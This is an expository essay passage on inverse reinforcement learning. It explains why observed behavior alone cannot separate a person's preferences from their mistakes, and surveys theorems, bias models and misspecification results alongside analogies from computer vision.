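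The result doesn't depend on that one odd planner. Suppose the owner prefers either less or more in each situation, which allows four reward functions. There are also four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the four reward functions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners, and for any given reward function exactly 64 of them produce the observed policy. An observer who thinks all 256 equally likely gives the observed behavior a probability of 64/256, or 1/4, whatever the owner wants. By Bayes' rule, that observer ends up believing just what they believed at the start. In general,

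$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this has no value until someone supplies *P(p)*, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see here a case of David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies, by itself, what ought to be. Even for a perfectly rational chooser, behavior leaves some features of the reward open, as the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but an unknown planner leaves all of them open.

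### No safe way to help

A cautious helper might give up on finding the right reward function and look for a course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. The helper's *regret* is the reward that the best possible course of action would have earned, minus what the helper's own course of action earns. Write Reg(π, *R*) for the regret of a helper who follows policy π when the person's reward function is *R*. Then for any π,

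$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half as bad as the worst regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent whose reward signal is unreliable. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of *t* steps, and pairs each reward function *R* with its mirror image, 1 − *R*. A helper who earns a total of *G* under *R* earns *t* − *G* under the mirror image. If the best and worst possible totals under *R* are *M* and *m*, the helper's regret is *M* − *G* under *R* and *G* − *m* under the mirror image. These regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them must be (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing the *R* with the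 widest gap between *M* and *m* gives the bound.

Suppose a helper chooses amounts for the pantry's owner in both situations and earns one point each time the amount is what the owner wants. Choosing less both times earns two points if the owner wants less and none if the owner wants more. Flipping a coin each time earns one point on average, whatever the owner wants. No helper can guarantee a higher average, so without an assumption about the owner's planner, even years of studying the owner can't improve the worst-case result over flipping a coin.

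A NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) pointed out that this theorem was easy to adapt from Everitt and colleagues, and that the real novelty was the result about simplicity. "No free lunch" theorems like this one seldom matter in practice, because they hold when all possibilities are weighted equally, and a preference for simple explanations is usually enough to avoid the problem.

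### Absurd explanations are short

Armstrong and Mindermann list three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy while explaining nothing. In the first, an indifferent planner always outputs the policy, and the reward function is zero everywhere. In the second, a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both signs in the greedy pair, so the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. The table shows all three for the pantry's owner, along with the sensible explanation and its reversal.

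| Explanation | Shop: reward for less, more | Sofa: reward for less, more | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | takes the higher in the shop, the lower on the sofa |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | outputs "less, more" whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | takes the higher |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | takes the lower |
| Sensible, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | takes the lower in the shop, the higher on the sofa |

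Every row gives less in the shop and more on the sofa. The greedy planner, for instance, picks the option with the higher score. In the shop, less scores 1 and more scores 0, so it picks less. On the sofa, the scores are swapped, so it picks more. The anti-greedy planner picks the option with the lower score, which is −1 for less in the shop and −1 for more on the sofa, with the other option scoring 0 each time.

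Each row implies a different way to run the pantry. On the sensible explanation, the pantry should stock few chips. On its reversal, the owner loves chips and shops badly, so the pantry should stock a lot. On the indifferent explanation, nothing matters. On the greedy one, the owner needs no help, and on the anti-greedy one, the pantry should do the opposite of everything the owner does. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics. A theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts is silly but harmless, since anyone can use it to make the same predictions. But reward functions that predict the same human behavior can lead a machine to act differently when it maximizes them.

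Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest program for someone's whole policy is a million bits long, and that any small programming step takes 100 bits. Running a planner on a reward function is one such step, and it turns any compatible pair into the policy. So every compatible pair must take at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise adding that step would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate pair can be written as the policy plus a small step, such as "give 1 for whatever this program does", so it takes at most 1,000,100 bits, within 200 bits of the minimum.

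Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds little to the length of an explanation. The reversed planner is defined by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applied to the reversed reward function, it gives *p*(−(−*R*)), which is *p*(*R*), the same policy. So the true explanation of a person's behavior always has an alternative of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

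Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting computing time as well as length would seem to penalize the greedy pair, because to choose among 1,000 actions its planner has to evaluate the reward function 1,000 times, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann get around this with a planner that checks whether the reward function is merely a wrapper around a policy and, if so, runs the policy once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because zero is the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but someone could then use the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

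### Is the sensible explanation any longer?

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation within 200 bits of the minimum can still be far less probable than the shortest one. If the sensible pair were the shortest by only 20 bits, it would be about a million times as probable as its nearest rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be long, which they only conjecture.

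Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to specify how far the person falls short in every situation. In an experiment on *anchoring*, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to say how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail because the person's shortfall is the same in every situation. It is zero in the indifferent and greedy pairs and total in the anti-greedy one. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

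These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behavior, which has to reproduce the same anchoring effects for chocolate and wine. If brains work by passing wants through a fallible planner, the shortest program for a person's behavior might do so too. The greedy pair would then be the sensible one with an extra step, and Occam's razor would correctly favor the sensible pair. It is equally possible that brains have no such division, in which case the shortest program would not describe wants. Nobody has settled this. The NIPS referee complained that an early draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it, but the reply to the review persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score.

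The reversed twin is harder to dismiss. It may be a few bits longer or shorter than the original, depending on notation. Economists usually describe a person as maximizing utility, and engineers often describe a machine as minimizing cost. A program that looks for the lowest number is as short as one that looks for the highest, and neither program specifies whether the number measures what the person likes or what the person hates. Assuming that people get what they want more often than not settles the case of someone who picks cake 90% of the time. It doesn't settle the case of the chips, because the owner does the right thing in one situation out of two under both the sensible explanation and the reversed one.

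### Why vision escapes

The greedy explanation corresponds to the painter's flat canvas under a plain floodlight. The reward function contains every detail of the behavior, and the planner adds as little as the floodlight does. The indifferent explanation corresponds to the lighting designer's blank white sheet, because the reward function is blank and all the detail is in the planner, as it is in the light.

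General description length would give vision little reason to prefer a folded sheet over a flat painting that looks the same. A painter who can describe a canvas with any program can write "whatever a sheet with three painted strips, folded twice, would look like from here", which is barely longer than a description of the folded sheet. In the workshop this trick saves no money, because the painter charges for each polygon on the canvas, however short the instructions for painting it. On this account, vision avoids the painter's explanation by relying on specific prices for paint, metal and light.

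Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, built a program that works this way and tested it on photographs of objects whose reflectance was known. It looks for the cheapest combination of paint, shape and light that exactly reproduces an image. Seven costs guide it, among them that paint should rarely change from point to point, that surfaces should rarely bend, and that a scene should contain only a few shades of paint. Barron and Malik fitted the costs and their relative weights to ten objects and tested the program on ten others. These are its errors in estimating reflectance from gray images:

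| Version | Reflectance error |
|---|---|
| All paint: flat shape, plain light | 0.0426 |
| Retinex | 0.0265 |
| Full program | 0.0177 |
| Without the cost for many shades | 0.0261 |
| Without the cost for uneven paint | 0.0255 |
| Without the cost for unusual light | 0.0212 |
| Without the special search method | 0.0426 |

The all-paint answer has more than twice the error of the full program. Barron and Malik describe the penalty for using many shades as a form of Occam's razor, and removing it increases the error more than removing any other single penalty. Simplicity clearly helps, but it is one of seven penalties, and its form here is specific to paint. The program starts its search from the all-paint answer, and without the special search method it hardly moves from there, even with all seven penalties. The experiment did not compare these penalties with general description length,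 which no program can compute, so it supports domain-specific penalties without ruling out the alternative.

Domain-specific prices can also be wrong. In *The Modal Workshop*, a commentary on the workshop story, Jepson considers a picture of a rectangle that is half dark and half light. People see a flat rectangle with one half painted, which costs $18 on the workshop's fee list: $8 to cut the sheet, $5 for paint and $5 for a floodlight. Bending a plain sheet at a right angle costs only $15. But the bent sheet matches the picture only from one exact viewpoint, and the list has no charge for that coincidence. Barron and Malik's program has a similar weakness. One of its penalties is based on the assumption that surfaces face all directions equally often, and on color images under natural light the reflectance estimates were slightly better without that penalty.

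Jepson asks how a perceiver can get by with inaccurate priors, and one answer is that a typical image contains enough evidence to outweigh them. A viewer who can't tell a folded sheet from a flat painting of one can also step to the side, where the two will look different. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't get more evidence this way, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts the same behavior. The observer also has nothing like the measured reflectances to which Barron and Malik fitted their cost functions.

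One objection to the whole argument is that program length depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair must be very short in some language. Armstrong and Mindermann agree. One could even design a language in which the pair's entire description is "0". Their result covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as running a planner or reversing a sign. But someone who picks a language because it describes human wants briefly is choosing a prior over human wants, and the information for that prior has to come from somewhere other than simplicity.

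### Three boxes of chocolates

People do infer each other's wants, often well enough to choose a decent present. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are structural priors about which reward functions are likely for people or what counts as roughly rational behavior.

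Armstrong's essay *Three anchorings* shows how much inferred preferences depend on these assumptions. In each of three cases, changing one detail of a sale changes the price people will pay for chocolates.

- The buyer thinks about a high or a low number, taken from a social security number, before naming a price.
- The seller is polite or very rude.
- The chocolates are delicious or disgusting.

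Only the number case comes from an experiment. Armstrong predicts the results of the other two, and those predictions are fairly safe. Suppose the price is $10 in one version of each case and $8 in the other. The three records then have the same form, and each has two possible explanations. Either the detail is part of what the buyer values, and the buyer acts on it correctly, or it is irrelevant to the buyer's values and distorts the price.

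Almost everyone calls the effect of the flavor a preference and the effect of the number a bias, since nobody argues that people value paying prices close to numbers they have just heard. People disagree about the effect of the rude seller. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but a person might reasonably care about how a purchase feels or whom it rewards. More sales data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what should count as a reason.

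People also don't always agree with one another, or with themselves, about how to interpret behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a division of someone's behavior into wants and mistakes also reflects the person who made it.

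How many normative assumptions a machine would need is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and those labels let the machine learn from everything else people have written. At first, the machine treats a psychology paper about anchoring only as more human behavior to predict. Once it has a rough idea of what a bias is, it can use the paper as information about biases. In the pessimistic one, wants and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Anchoring looks formally much like a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. The moral concern with purity seems to reuse part of the machinery of disgust. A machine could then sort the labeled examples correctly but make mistakes as soon as it had to sort new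 ones.

Even assumptions that rule out the absurd pairs can leave a great deal unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well and an observer who knows only that this person's average regret shrinks toward zero over time. In general, the observer can find out only which action the person likes best in each situation, not how the other actions rank. Assuming noisy rationality makes it possible to estimate the whole reward function, because the person then reveals something about the less attractive options by sometimes choosing them.

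### Looking inside

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behavior. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and the difference might be visible in their brains.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one pair of hole cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

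Now suppose Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. In one version, the program estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls if the chance is below one half. It appears that we can tell from the code whether Alice wants to win or lose, which we couldn't tell from her call alone.

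Reading an agent's code can separate its wants from its mistakes only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "probability of winning" is easy to interpret because a programmer named it, but neurons have no such labels. To find the part of a brain that represents a person's wants, a scientist would first need to know what distinguishes a want from a habit, a belief or a bias. Brain data could show that the number and the flavor affect the price of chocolates through different circuits, but calling one circuit a source of error and the other a source of value would still require a normative assumption.

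## Which assumptions about how people choose make the inference reliable?

Neither a longer record of behavior nor a brain scan can show which of a person's acts are mistakes, so an observer has to assume something about how the person chooses. The possible assumptions range from perfect rationality to a detailed list of human weaknesses. They differ in how much they let the observer learn and in how inaccurate they can be before the observer infers the wrong preferences.

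### A perfect chooser and a noisy one

Suppose a commuter can drive home by the highway, the bridge or the lakeside road. If one road were best, a perfectly rational commuter would take it every day that conditions stayed the same. Their trips would show which road was best, but not how the other two compare. Real commuters vary their route, which a perfectly rational commuter would not do under those conditions.

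Noisy rationality allows for the variation and learns from it. For any two actions *a* and *a′*,

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(a')} = b\,[Q(a)-Q(a')],$$

where *b* again measures rationality and *Q* is the long-run value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus the value of whatever it leads to. If the commuter takes the highway 60% of the time, the bridge 30% and the lakeside road 10%, the first gap is ln 2, or 0.69, and the second is ln 3, or 1.10. The commuter's preference for the bridge over the lakeside road is therefore about 1.6 times as strong as the preference for the highway over the bridge, whatever *b* is.

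Economists use the same formula but explain it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an August 2026 survey by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, describes how the two fields arrived at nearly identical mathematics. In economists' discrete choice models, the commuter always picks the best road, but the observer can't see all the reasons for the choice, such as a friend who needs a lift. If these hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match those of noisy rationality. IRL researchers have often treated the same variation as error, or as a taste for acting unpredictably.

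No record of choices can distinguish between these explanations, but what a helper should do depends on which one is right. When someone who usually picks cake picks fruit, an economist's model implies that fruit is the better choice today, while a model of careless choice implies that the person probably made a mistake.

The formula also recovers only differences in long-run value. With 100 situations and three possible actions in each, behavior supplies 200 independent probabilities, but there are 300 rewards to find. Rawat and Rust give a trivial solution that always fits, in which the reward for each action equals the logarithm of its probability. Under this solution, the commuter is rewarded for each turn, and getting home doesn't matter. This closely resembles the greedy explanation, in which people want exactly what they do. It predicts the commuter's choices perfectly until the bridge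 closes. After that, it may predict that the commuter will still take the turns that used to lead home.

To avoid such solutions, economists usually fix how much people discount the future, assume that people's beliefs match the actual odds, and fix the reward of one action in every situation, which leaves 200 unknowns for 200 probabilities. For example, in a study the survey describes, Lee and colleagues (2026) modeled readers of serialized fiction and set the reward for quitting a story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such a fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit behavior perfectly but make wrong predictions about new circumstances.

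Within these limits the approach has worked on a large scale. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16% to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL. Driving is a favorable case because few people are tempted to take a slow route and later regret it. It also hardly matters for a navigation app whether the inferred rewards are the real ones, as long as the routes are good.

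### The donut store on the way

A noisy-rationality model would infer the wrong preferences for someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, however well it predicted the next cigarette. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They build specific weaknesses into their model of how a person plans, and infer those weaknesses together with what the person wants.

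One of these weaknesses is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value. With *k* = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Evans and colleagues call people *naive* if they don't foresee such reversals and *sophisticated* if they do.

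Their main example is a small street grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes one of the donut stores, and ends up eating donuts there. Beth goes to the café by a longer route that avoids this store.

Invented numbers show how one set of wants can produce both walks. A donut is worth 10 on arrival, and the café's meal is worth 24, felt one step after arrival. The donut stores are five and six steps away. The café is eight steps away by the short route and ten by the long one. With *k* = 1, the discounted values are:

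| Seen from | First donut store | Second donut store | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 1.67 | 1.43 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| The second store's door | | 10 | 6 | |

At the starting point, the café by the short route looks best to Alice, so she sets off that way. At the door of the second donut store, the donut is worth 10 and the café only 6, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same, so she rules out the short route. The long route, worth 2.00, is still better than the nearer donut store, worth 1.67, so she takes it.

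An observer can work backward from this to the café's value. If a donut is worth 10, Alice's walk requires the café to be worth more than 16.7, or she would have gone to the nearer donut store. It must also be worth less than 40, or she would have walked past the second store. Beth's walk puts the café between 20 and 40. Both women prefer the café, although Alice ate donuts. Alice's walk makes no sense to an observer who allows only for noise, because wanting a donut doesn't explain why she passed the nearer store, and wanting the café doesn't explain why she never got there.

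Evans and colleagues' program accounts for wants, beliefs, discounting and noise together, and starts by treating every value in a set range as equally likely. In one test, a person ate at the donut chain twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

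Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people learned that Alice and Beth knew the neighborhood and had gone straight to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible for Beth's.

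Temptation was a minor explanation for a third group, who knew nothing about the walkers. They wrote that Alice hadn't known about the nearer donut store or that she liked the second one better, and that Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the walks only if the café's value falls in a narrow band like the one above, while false beliefs explain them over a wider range of values.

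Alice is fictional, and agreement with human judges doesn't make the program right about her. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human opinion. The program also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only by considering a short list of planners. None of these planners would make someone who wants donuts systematically avoid them, so the program never tests the reversed explanation. The 0.59 also depends on a prior, and it rises if the program treats very careless choice as less likely.

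### Weaknesses that give people away

It seems natural that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to read. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, expected this as well and found that it often isn't so. They started with the standard formula for the value of being in a situation *s*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here *P* is the probability that action *a* leads to situation *s′*, *r* is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A rational person takes the action that achieves the maximum. Each bias changes one part of the formula.

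| Part of the formula | Biased version |
|---|---|
| max, the best action | choosing noisily among actions |
| *P*, the odds | optimism, pessimism, or an illusion of control |
| *r*, the reward | caring more about losses than gains |
| the sum of present and future reward | caring only about the most intense moment |
| γ, the discount factor | short-sightedness |

For example, someone with an illusion of control might square all the probabilities and rescale them to add up to one. A plan that works 80% of the time then seems to work 94% of the time.

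Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Inferring it from the person's behavior or statements would already require assumptions about their biases. The simulated people lived in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact form and strength of a person's bias used Bayes' rule to infer their reward function. With enough data, the observer did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every kind of bias except the one about losses.

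Their ice-field example shows why. The field has a hole in it, with a large reward on the far side and a small one nearby. A rational walker goes around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 1 or 0, but a short-sighted walker takes the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can infer its value from the short-sighted walker's choice.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation where the driver could have one of four sets of preferences. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four sets led to much the same driving, and the probability the observer gave the true set stayed at about 25%, no better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made the driver pull off the road to pass the car in front, and the observer's typical probability for the true set rose to about 50%.

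A person's bias is informative only to an observer who makes the right assumption about it. Shading works similarly in vision. A folded sheet of white card looks flat under perfectly even light, but light from one side makes the folds visible to anyone who knows roughly where the light comes from.

When the observer instead assumed noisy rationality for people with other biases, the results could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behavior altogether. Chan and colleagues scored observers by how little probability they gave to the truth, which penalizes confident errors heavily. With two possibilities, an observer who gives each 50% has a loss of 0.69, and an observer who is 99% sure of the wrong one has a loss of 4.6. In the ice field, a very short-sighted walker never considers the distant reward. An observer who assumes noisy rationality sees the walker take the near reward and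 concludes that it must be worth almost as much as the distant one. Watching the same walk again would only strengthen this preference illusion.

The observer doesn't need an exact model of how people choose. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they have not tested this with people.

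### When a small error stays small

These simulations can't show how accurate a model of human choice has to be in general. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small errors in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

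A single observation can be enough to make the inference fail badly. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and an observer wants to infer whether they like high or low settings. The person chooses 0.9. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, the best estimate is a strong taste for high settings. But suppose that people who love the lowest settings have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be to choose a setting within a particular interval around 0.9, and that this interval is a trillionth wide. They would still choose a setting in that interval less than once in a thousand tries, so the noisy-rational model describes their behavior almost perfectly. Yet their probability density is now highest around 0.9, and the observer's estimate is nearly as wrong as it could be.

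Hong and colleagues proved that if actions vary continuously, one can construct a quirk of this kind for any assumed model and any set of observations. They also explain that this needn't cause much worry, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the observations fell, and an ordinary sample of the person's behavior would rarely line up with it that way.

The guarantee holds when the log-probability of each action, as a function of the person's wants, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Then

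$$\text{expected squared reward error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{model error}.$$

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones. If a person picks the first of two options 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.026. With *c* = 0.5, the typical reward error is then at most 0.32. A prediction of 75% would lower that limit to 0.17.

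Roughly, the condition means that if an action loses appeal as a person's wants shift in one direction, it can't regain that appeal as they shift further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The quirk around 0.9 violates this condition, and so does a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, so it isn't safe to assume the condition holds.

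They also tested the idea on ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. People misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skillful play would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. As Hong and colleagues moved the assumed model step by step toward the way these people played, the error in the pad's location shrank without sudden jumps. The result is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and the players had been given their goal.

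### Impatience and slippery floors

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors each common model tolerates, given unlimited data. Their looser standard of success requires the same course of action to be best under both the inferred and the true rewards, while the stricter one requires both to rank all courses of action in the same order.

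| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates under the looser standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | none | not even a correct model meets it |
| Noisy rationality | any, if the person still takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | a wrong value of *b* |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

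Maximum causal entropy, a model related to noisy rationality, assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It closely matches the economists' model in which people have reasons the observer can't see.

Under the looser standard, an observer who assumes noisy rationality can find the commuter's best road from almost any pattern of choices, as long as the commuter takes that road most often. But the assumption fails when a person makes a mistake more often than not, as the smart pantry owner does by snacking on the sofa.

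The table assumes that the observer knows how much the person discounts the future and how the world responds to actions. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models is robust to an error in either one. Their first proof covered only a perfect match between inferred and true rewards, and they supposed that a small error would still give a similar answer, but they disproved this two years later.

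Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all courses of action the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward function that far from the true one is about as useful as one picked at random. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three models guarantees a distance below 0.5.

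Suppose, for example, that a commuter can stop at a bar on the way home, and that stopping makes the evening about 5 points better than going straight home. An altered set of rewards adds 900 points for reaching the bar and subtracts 1,000 for the walk home one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so an observer who assumes that factor can't tell the original rewards from the altered ones. If the commuter's real factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and the altered rewards make the stop 5 points worse than going straight home. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the added rewards are larger. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

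Wrong assumptions about how the world responds to a person's actions cause similar mistakes. A person who tries to step right on a slippery floor might move right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, equally often. They might gain 1 point for each of these moves, or they might lose 1 point for moving straight right and gain 2 for each diagonal move. Both sets of rewards average 1 point, so the person behaves the same way on the slippery floor under either set. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the person wants to step right under the first set and avoid it under the second. Observers can also be wrong about which options a person has, which is the subject of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If someone eats at the café because everything else is closed, an observer who doesn't know this would think they love vegetables.

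Weak preferences cause a further problem. Someone who picks cake 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, yet their behavior is almost identical. Ignoring rewards below a minimum size doesn't solve this, because large rewards can cancel each other, as they did at the bar.

Hong and colleagues also studied wrong discount factors and found that the error stays within a bound. The two results don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the behavior best. That assumption rules out the bar example, where two fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring reward error by squared distance, since a slight liking and a slight dislike are close together by that measure but lead to opposite actions.

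The bound can also be very loose. With two options, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, Hong and colleagues' formula guarantees only that the model error is at most 4.4. A model that predicts a coin flip for someone who always makes the same choice has an error of 0.69. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, errors grew gradually as the discount factor became less accurate, but those simulations had only one unknown reward.

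Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, and hardly anyone would believe that a commuter assigns 900 points to arriving at a bar and minus 1,000 to leaving it. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting which reward functions the observer considers might remove such cases, provided that the true one is still included. This may partly explain why the simulated observers of Chan and colleagues, which chose among only 64 reward functions, could get the strength of a bias wrong and still do fairly well. To make the inference reliable, the observer therefore needs a prior over wants as well as an assumption about the planner, just as the stage-set workshop needed a price for paint as well as for light.

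### Giving up the expert

Much of the IRL research from 2025 and 2026 in Rawat and Rust's survey relaxes assumptions other than rationality. For instance, Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) and Kang and colleagues (2025) estimate rewards from recorded sequences of events, without a formula for how the world responds to each action. This helps with large problems where nobody could write such a formula. Both methods still assume that people choose by the noisy-rationality formula.

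Anderson and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, did drop the assumption that people understand their situation correctly. They studied where professional tennis players chose to serve. A player presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and inferred what each server believed about the effect of serving in different directions. A photographer similarly puts a gray card of known reflectance in a scene to infer the light from the card's appearance. The method works only where the observer can be sure what the person wants, which is reasonable to assume on a tennis court but much less so in a kitchen.

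*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* goes further in dropping the assumption that the person is an expert, but its weak assumption about regret generally lets an observer infer only the person's favorite action in each situation. The same is true if the observer assumes only that the person chooses the best action more often than any other. A helper who wants to know what the person would choose if the favorite were unavailable needs a stronger assumption about how the person chooses, and that assumption can be wrong in more ways.

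The table below ranks the assumptions from most to least tolerant of error about the planner. The first assumption is also among the least informative. The order is partly a matter of judgment, because the theorems concern the worst case and the simulations cover a handful of small worlds.

| Assumption about the planner | What it identifies | What breaks it | Closest assumption in vision |
|---|---|---|---|
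| The best action is the most common one | the best action in each situation | a mistake the person makes more often than not | the brighter of two patches is usually the lighter surface |
| The person has some mix of listed biases, of unknown strength | wants that the person often fails to act on, though several explanations may fit | a bias missing from the list | shadows and slanted light are possible, at a price |
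| The person has one known type of bias | sometimes more than rational behavior would reveal | the wrong type of bias | the light comes from a roughly known direction |
| Choice follows the noisy-rationality formula exactly | the order and relative spacing of long-run values | systematic bias, false beliefs, the wrong discount factor | the light is even, apart from random grain |
| The person always chooses the best action | the best action in each situation | any lapse | every sharp edge is a change of paint |

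## Does watching a person in many situations remove the ambiguity?

An observer who watches a person in one unchanging setting can't tell what the person wants, even if the observer knows how the person plans. A single photograph is ambiguous in the same way, because many combinations of paint and light could have produced it. A second photograph of the same scene under different light helps, because the paint has stayed the same.

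*Deriving Intrinsic Images from Image Sequences* (Weiss, 2001) builds a method on this idea. The method takes a series of pictures from a fixed camera and estimates one reflectance map for the whole series and a separate illumination map for each picture. The problem is still ill-posed because, at each point, ten pictures give ten luminances but there are eleven unknowns: one reflectance and ten illuminations. Weiss therefore added the assumption that shadow edges seldom fall on any particular spot.

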